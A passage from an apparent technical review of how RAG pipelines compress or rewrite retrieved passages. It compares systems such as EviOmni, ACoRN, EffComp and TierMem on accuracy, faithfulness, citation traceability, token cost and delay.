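| CompAct | 30.2 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 41.0 |
| Refiner | 37.6 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 18.7 | 43.2 |
| EXIT | 60.0 | 51.5 | 41.1 | 14.4 | 41.8 |
| Provence | 64.7 | 58.1 | 45.1 | 19.6 | 46.9 |
| R2U | 73.1 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 26.1 | 58.9 |

All four existing systems scored lower on average than the raw passages. Most of the shortfall for CompAct and Refiner comes from AmbigQA, and both did slightly better than the raw passages on 2WikiMultihopQA. On two sets of web questions, MS MARCO and CRAG, all four again scored lower than the raw passages, while R2U beat the raw passages by 1.0 and 1.9 points. When Kim and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model a prompt adapted from CompAct, its rewrites beat the raw passages on all six benchmarks, so CompAct's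 results aren't due to the idea of summarising for the question.

These scores measure only the answers, so R2U's gains don't show that its rewrites are faithful, and the losses could come from missing facts, changed facts or both.

### Reasoning before extracting evidence

Zhao and colleagues trained their system to reason about the passages before condensing them. They first tested this with ordinary fine-tuning on about 620 examples from DeepSeek-R1. When the model reasoned first, the condensed evidence left out the reference answer in 25% of cases on Natural Questions and 32% on HotpotQA, compared with 29% and 39% without reasoning. The reasoning text left out the answer less often (23% and 29%), so the model sometimes found the answer but then omitted it from the evidence.

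The full system, EviOmni, uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes several responses, each with a section of reasoning and a section of evidence. It then produces three answers per response from different combinations of text:

- from the passages and the reasoning, with the evidence hidden
- from the evidence alone, with the passages and the reasoning hidden
- from all three texts

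The average F1 of these answers makes up 80% of the reward. Another 10% depends on length and favours reasoning that is longer than the evidence and evidence that is much shorter than the passages. The last 10% is for using the right format. The training method, GRPO, then compares each response with the others for the same question:

A = (R − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

R is the response's reward, and a positive A makes similar responses more likely. The lower limit of 0.1 on the divisor keeps tiny differences in reward from producing large values of A. For example, rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 have a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by that would give A values of −1 and 1, whereas dividing by 0.1 gives −0.1 and 0.1.

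Hiding the passages ensures that the second answer tests the evidence itself, but not where it came from. If the model writes a correct answer from memory into the evidence, the reward is the same as for an answer from the passages.

The 1.5-billion-parameter EviOmni model shortened the passages for Natural Questions 38-fold, while exact match fell only from 42.0% to 41.1%. Exact match rose from 19.2% to 20.5% on HotpotQA and from 11.8% to 18.0% on MuSiQue, although the model was trained only on Natural Questions. These scores measure only the answers, and Zhao and colleagues did not reward or measure faithfulness to the original passages.

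An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how an unfaithful rewrite could mislead a search agent. The task is to name the award for which a book was a finalist, given that the book grew out of the article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?". The correct answer is the Pulitzer Prize. EviOmni correctly reports that the passages don't mention an award, but adds that such articles are often nominated for awards "like the National Magazine Award". Nothing in the passages printed in the paper supports this addition. A search agent without EviOmni's evidence also answered "National Magazine Award", so it might well have taken the addition as confirmation. Zhao and colleagues use the example to show EviOmni helping an agent decline to answer, and two of EviOmni's three outputs for the question do state plainly that the information is missing.

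### Training against false and irrelevant documents

Search results can contain false or irrelevant text, and a rewriter may pick up a wrong fact from one document when another has the right one. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Kim, 2025) describes ACoRN, a training method for this problem. A shorter paper, *ACoRN* (2025), also presents the method.

The method starts from questions with five retrieved documents each and counts a document as good evidence if it contains the reference answer. When at least two documents contain the answer, a program may replace it in one of them with a wrong name, date or place. If exactly two do, the program alters the first, the second or neither with equal probability. GPT-3.5 then writes a summary from only the documents that still contain the answer. The compressor, a T5-large model, is trained to produce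 that summary from all five documents, so it must learn which ones to ignore.

Kim tested whether this helps by also altering documents in the test data. The table shows exact match scores before and after the alteration, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader.

| Benchmark | Trained with altered documents | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.8 → 32.7 | 35.2 → 32.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.2 → 57.3 | 58.6 → 57.4 |
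| PopQA | 45.6 → 44.4 | 44.1 → 41.8 |

Scores fell less with the special training on all three benchmarks. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, however, the two versions ended with nearly the same scores, because the specially trained one started slightly lower. The special training gave a clear advantage only on PopQA, of 2.6 points.

It isn't clear what the compressor learns from this. If one document names Valadar and another names Tarrow, the text alone may give no reason to prefer either. The compressor could follow the majority when there are more documents, detect that a substituted name fits its sentence badly, or rely on prior knowledge. Relying on prior knowledge would help against false documents but could lead it to overwrite a correct fact that conflicts with that knowledge. The gain on PopQA is mild evidence against this explanation, since the compressor has little prior knowledge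 of the benchmark's rare subjects.

Kim measured answer accuracy and how often the answer remained after compression, but not faithfulness. On altered data from Natural Questions, ACoRN's summaries contained the reference answer 64% of the time when at least one document did, compared with 50% for RECOMP's. On TriviaQA the difference was one point. This test compares the summary with the documents more directly than a reader model's accuracy does, because it counts only questions for which the documents contain the answer. But it relies on string matching, so it doesn't check what the summary says about the answer.

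## Keeping source text in the pipeline

Training made QREAM's rewrites more faithful, but 9.2% of their facts still had no support in the passages. An operator can also limit the damage by using a component that can only copy from the source, or by keeping the source passages available so that a later step can correct or bypass a bad rewrite.

### Copying sentences instead of rewriting them

EffComp, the extractive compressor from Tungsununtham and colleagues, can't put a new name or date into a passage because it only keeps or drops sentences. It works in two steps:

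1. A reranker, which scores each document's relevance to the question, keeps the best 10 of 30 retrieved documents and puts the most relevant first.
2. A sentence selector with 149 million parameters reads the question and all the remaining sentences together, and marks each sentence as "keep" or "discard". The reader gets the kept sentences as one text.

The selector first learns to keep sentences that contain the reference answer. That isn't enough for multi-hop questions, where a sentence without the answer may supply the link to it. A second phase therefore uses reinforcement learning, along with imitation of the best selections found so far. The reward is

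r = α + (1 − α)(1 − τ) if the reader answers correctly

r = −(1 − α)(1 − τ) if it doesn't

Here τ is the length of the selected text divided by the length of the original, and α is 0.95. A correct answer from a tenth of the text earns 0.995, and a wrong answer from the same text earns −0.045, so the reward depends far more on correctness than on brevity. Like the rewards for CORE and EviOmni, this one doesn't compare the output with the source. That is much less of a problem here because the selector can't output a memorized answer.

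HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. The selector kept 76% of them after the first phase and 91% after both phases. A sentence counted as kept if at least half of its tokens remained.

The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, with Gemma 2 9B as the reader. The numbers in brackets show how many times shorter the text became.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
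|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 34.6 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 77.4 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 27.9 (132) | 21.0 (127) | 27.6 (48) | 73.0 (139) |
| CompAct | 31.2 (49) | 16.8 (55) | 27.8 (44) | 77.6 (50) |
| EffComp | 36.3 (40) | 25.0 (19) | 29.0 (14) | 79.5 (50) |
| EffComp without the reranker | 37.4 (27) | 28.9 (12) | 31.1 (10) | 78.9 (33) |

EffComp beat both abstractive systems on all four benchmarks. On 2WikiMultihopQA it did worse than using the raw documents, and the reranker seems to be responsible, since reranking without sentence selection lowered accuracy to 23.8%. A reranker that scores each document separately can easily drop one that is useful only alongside another.

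EffComp's effect on accuracy varies among commercial readers. On 500 HotpotQA questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 28.0% to 45.0%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 35.8% to 35.0%. Claude's score on the raw documents is strangely low for such a capable model, and Tungsununtham and colleagues don't explain it, so I would not give much weight to the size of that gain.

EffComp was also tested on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, with the documents cut to fit Gemma's input limit. Accuracy rose from 40.5% to 50.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA questions but fell from 12.5% to 10.5% on questions about stories and scripts. The selector can read at most 8,192 tokens at once, so for longer inputs it depends on the reranker to discard the right material.

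### Copied sentences that lose their context

A sentence copied exactly can still mislead without its context. Suppose a source contains these three sentences: "In 1960, a magazine printed a rumour about *The Ferryman's Ledger*. Edwin Tarrow was the novel's real author. The magazine withdrew the story a week later." A selector that keeps only the middle sentence gives the reader a false answer. Pronouns can cause a similar problem. EffComp's text about *The Mask* began with "He" and never identified the actor.

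Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, call this kind of failure referential dangling. It occurs when a compressor keeps a relevant sentence but drops the text needed to interpret or use it. In one example, the question is which county Tim DuBois was born in. The compressor kept a sentence about DuBois and another that places Southwest City in McDonald County. It dropped the sentence saying he was born in Southwest City, and the reader model replied that it didn't know.

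Many compressors score each piece of text separately and keep the highest-scoring pieces that fit the length limit. Suppose there is room for two sentences of equal length. The sentence with the answer scores 0.9, an irrelevant one scores 0.6, and the one that links the answer to the question scores 0.5. The compressor keeps the answer and the irrelevant sentence, although the answer and the linking sentence would also have fit.

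Hu and colleagues measured this with Beaver, a compressor that keeps whole chunks of text, set to retain 30% of the tokens. Among questions for which the paragraph with the answer survived, the paragraph that introduced the linking person or place was missing in 34% of cases on HotpotQA and 54% on both 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. On a broader HotpotQA sample, the rate was only 6% when Beaver kept 70% of the text. The measure relies on word overlap, but a manual check confirmed 38 of 40 flagged cases.

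Five other compressors had the same problem on a shared set of 184 HotpotQA questions, and the rates for all six ranged from 32% to 60%. EffComp wasn't one of the six. Its selector considers the sentences together, which should help, but it still drops about 9% of the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators marked as necessary.

Hu and colleagues tested long inputs using 80 documents from LongBench-v2. On average, 30.5% of the kept sentences mentioned something whose first mention had been removed, and every document had at least one such sentence. This test is looser, because a reader often doesn't need the first mention of a well-known city or company to understand a later one.

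With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the reader, putting the missing paragraph back raised accuracy on the affected questions from 28.7% to 57.5% on HotpotQA and from 14.7% to 49.0% on MuSiQue. The researchers removed other paragraphs to make room, so the text didn't get longer.

Stronger reader models lose less accuracy when text is missing. On the affected MuSiQue questions, GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% with the compressed text and 86.3% when both necessary paragraphs were present. It probably filled many of the gaps from prior knowledge, so those answers would be correct but unsupported by the text. On the shared HotpotQA questions, many of which had no missing link, it scored 91.3% either way.

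The researchers knew which paragraph to restore because the benchmarks label the necessary ones. To select text without these labels, they trained a small classifier to pick up to three dropped sentences that the kept text seemed to depend on. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen3's accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3% and the share of text kept from 30% to 31%. Adding the same number of random sentences raised accuracy to 58.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gains with three other compressors were smaller and not significant either.

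### Tracing claims back to the source

Copying also lets the system record where each sentence came from. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much of this traceability survives compression. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reader answered 944 ambiguous questions from the ASQA benchmark and 976 questions about research papers from QASPER. It received the compressed text as numbered items and had to cite an item for each statement. Mody set the compressors to keep a half, a quarter, a tenth or a twentieth of the text.

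A small entailment model then scored the citations against the compressed text and, separately, against the source. Copied sentences were linked to their source sentences. RECOMP's summaries have no such links, so a program took the ten source sentences with the most similar wording and kept any that alone entailed the summary text. Mody treated LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens, the same way.

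The table shows citation precision on ASQA with the compressors set to keep a quarter of the text. Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

| Method | Text actually kept | Checked against the compressed text | Checked against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reranked documents | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
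| Copied sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The RECOMP citations look the best of all only when they are checked against the summary instead of the source. Mody calls this "attribution laundering", because a claim gets credit for agreeing with text that the compressor wrote. The same gap appears when claims are checked instead of citations. The entailment model found no support in the summaries for 17% of the claims, and no support in the recovered source sentences for 88%.

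That 88% is not the share of claims that are false. Even with full documents, the entailment model marked 44% of claims as unsupported. The recovery step also misses any summary sentence that combines facts from two places. A hand check in the RECOMP paper found far fewer unfaithful summaries, so most of the loss may come from missing links to the source text and a strict checker rather than invented facts. A second entailment model showed a similar gap on 100 ASQA questions (0.78 against 0.13), but no one checked the verdicts by hand.

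How much a text can be shortened before its claims can no longer be traced to the source depends on the method. With copied sentences, precision was 0.43, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.42 as the share of text kept fell from 51% to 6%. The rate at which answers contained the reference strings dropped much more, from 34% with the full documents to 15% at the tightest setting. RECOMP's summaries were about equally short at every setting, so a gradual decline could not be measured, and the program found a source for only about 40% of the summary text. LLMLingua-2's precision fell steadily from 0.16 to 0.03.

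### Summaries that link to their originals

A system can also keep its summaries and link each one to the text it came from. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TierMem, a memory of this kind for agents that have to remember long conversations. It saves the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens that never change, and each summary includes the identifiers of the pages it came from.

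When a question arrives, TierMem finds the most relevant summaries. A small model, the router, decides whether they are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages, then, if necessary, searches the rest of the stored conversation. It can then save what it found as a new summary, again with links.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,540 questions about long conversations, the results were as follows.

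| System | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 s |
| TierMem with router | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 s |
| Original pages for every question | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 s |

Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem cut input tokens by 54.1%, but that figure leaves out the 584 tokens the router reads. With those included, the reduction is 46%. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval, TierMem recovered less of the accuracy lost by using only summaries. It scored 75.2%, compared with 67.8% for summaries only and 80.8% for the original pages.

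The links helped somewhat. Without them, TierMem had to search all the pages, and its accuracy on the questions it sent to the source fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. The router is a bigger weakness. Using the summaries alone produced wrong answers to 378 questions, and the router still relied on them for 106 of these. In 96 of those cases, the summaries did not contain the answer.

Most of the summaries' failures were omissions or vague wording, such as "her home country" in place of "Sweden", and a router has some chance of detecting those. A changed fact is harder to detect because the router receives the question and the summary but not the source. If a summary calls *The Ferryman's Ledger* "a novel by Edwin Tarrow", it looks sufficient to answer who wrote the book. TierMem would answer "Tarrow" and link to the page that names Valadar. Someone could later discover the error by following the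 link, but nothing in the system would prompt them to do so.

### A guarded pipeline

An operator who wants abstractive rewriting can combine several of these safeguards. No published study seems to have tested all the steps below together, and the evidence for the individual steps varies a lot.

1. The system stores the source passages with identifiers, and the rewriter attaches an identifier to each sentence it writes. TierMem tested links of this kind, but for summaries written before the question was known.
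2. The rewriter produces its text, or reports that the passages contain nothing relevant. R2U has this option, but its separate effect is unknown.
3. A program looks up every name, date and number from the rewrite in the source and rejects the rewrite if one is missing. Zhu and colleagues only propose rules for retaining such details.
4. A judge model compares the rewrite with the source, fact by fact, using Kaliutau's checklist. The evidence for the checklist comes only from planted errors.
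5. If the rewrite fails either check, the reader gets the source passages instead. TierMem tested a fallback, but one triggered by missing information, not by a changed fact.
6. For questions where an error would be costly, the reader gets both the rewrite and the source. In the HotpotQA test by Kim, Kim and colleagues, this made almost no difference on average, but its effect on distorted rewrites is unknown.

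The third step takes little computation and would catch an invented year or a name that came only from the model's memory. It would miss the *Ferryman's Ledger* error, because Tarrow's name appears in the source, as the translator. It would also reject harmless changes such as "twelve" for "12" unless the program treats them as equal. A stricter version could replace each name and figure with a code before rewriting and restore the originals afterwards. This would preserve spellings and figures, but the rewriter could still put the wrong code where the author's should be.

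The judge in the fourth step has a good chance of catching Tarrow if it requires support for every fact. The reader would then get the original passage, which names Valadar.

*Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides a little more evidence on fallback. On questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, RECOMP lowered the average score of 20 readers by 2.7 points. A version of RECOMP that could fall back to the raw text raised the average of 9 readers by 1.4 points. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups of readers differ, and it covers answer accuracy, not faithfulness.

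### Cost in tokens and delay

Checking a rewrite can cost more than rewriting saves. Let S be the length of the source, R the length of the rewrite, and F the share of rewrites that the check rejects. The rewriter reads S tokens and the judge reads S + R. On average, the reader gets

(1 − F) · R + F · S

In an invented example, S is 800, R is 130 and F is 17%. The reader then gets about 244 tokens on average instead of 800, but the rewriter and the judge together read 1,730. If one of their tokens costs c times as much as one of the reader's, the guarded pipeline is cheaper than plain RAG only when

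1,730c + 244 < 800

which means that c must be below about 0.32. Without the check, the limit would be about 0.84. Output tokens would lower both limits. Giving the reader both texts on every question can't save money at all, since its input grows to 930 tokens.

If the judge read only the most relevant 11% of the source, as in the test by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, its input would fall to about 218 tokens and the limit on c would rise to about 0.55. However, finding the relevant part also takes computation.

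Delay varies even more between systems. Tungsununtham and colleagues timed several compressors on 500 HotpotQA questions, one at a time, with Gemma as the reader.

| Method | Compression | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | none | 1.84 s | 1.84 s |
| EffComp | 0.08 s | 0.82 s | 0.90 s |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 2.84 s | 0.71 s | 3.55 s |
| CompAct | 16.30 s | 0.72 s | 17.02 s |

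Both abstractive systems took longer than plain RAG because they generate text one token at a time, whereas EffComp labels all its sentences in one pass. Adding a judge would increase the delay, so a live system would need a judge that gives only a short verdict, unlike the detailed checkers from *InFi-Check*.

### When rewriting is worth doing

In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four reader models, each with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, the same retrieved Wikipedia articles in 14 versions. They used 2,391 questions from Natural Questions, each answerable from a single article, and always included an article with the answer among the five supplied.

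For three of the four, no rewritten or shortened version did significantly better than the original text. The table shows some results for Qwen 3.5 9B. The third column is the share of articles that still supported the answer after the change, according to a judge model.

| Version | Length | Answer survives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Paraphrase | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% |
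| Short summary written for the question | 2% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| Summary of each section | 28% | 94.4% | 76.8% |
| Snippet chosen by a relevance model | 4% | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Snippet chosen by keywords | 4% | 52.8% | 60.7% |

Accuracy depended mainly on whether the text still contained the answer. If it did, wording, structure and length made little difference. The fourth reader, Mistral Nemo, was an exception. It performed poorly with the full set of articles, and its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 77.9% with one kind of section summary.

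The short summaries were almost as good as the originals, but writing them took about 59 seconds per question, while the reader took about 9 seconds to process the full articles. The researchers summarised the five articles one after another, and doing this in parallel would be faster. Using a smaller rewriter can also save time. Qwen's accuracy was 77.5% with summaries from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 77.6% with those from the 12-billion-parameter version, which took half as long. Accuracy fell to 71% with the 4-billion-parameter version and 47% with the smallest.

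Qwen scored 87.6% when it received only the article with the answer, higher than with any rewrite. An operator might therefore gain more from improving the search or filtering out irrelevant documents than from adding a rewriter.

The HotpotQA results from Li, Hua and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps more with multi-hop questions. Panthi and Abdelfattah found a similar pattern: summaries raised average scores by 13.6 points on HotpotQA and 18.4 on MuSiQue, but lowered them by 1.9 on NQ-Open and 0.4 on TriviaQA. The MuSiQue gain is somewhat inflated because the summariser could use up to 20 paragraphs, while readers given the raw text got only the first eight.

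The benefit also depends on the reader. Panthi and Abdelfattah compressed the documents for 500 HotpotQA questions with RECOMP's extractive version and gave the same compressed text to 20 readers. The weakest reader gained 23.8 points and the strongest lost 0.2, which shrank the gap between them from 31.8 points to 7.8. Across all the readers, compression corrected 19.1% of the answers and made about 12% wrong, so the raw documents were better for many questions even though the average rose.

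EXIT, another compressor that selects sentences, preserved more of the gap between the strongest and weakest readers (84% on the same questions), though it raised the average by only 1.7 points.

When an operator upgrades only the reader, a test that uses only the compressed text may show almost no improvement, and the operator may blame the new model for a limit that the compressor imposes. Compression can also change which model scores best. On MuSiQue, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had the best F1 with the raw passages, but GPT-4.1 mini beat it when both read the same summaries. Testing each new reader with and without the rewriter would reveal these effects and show whether the rewriter is still worth using.
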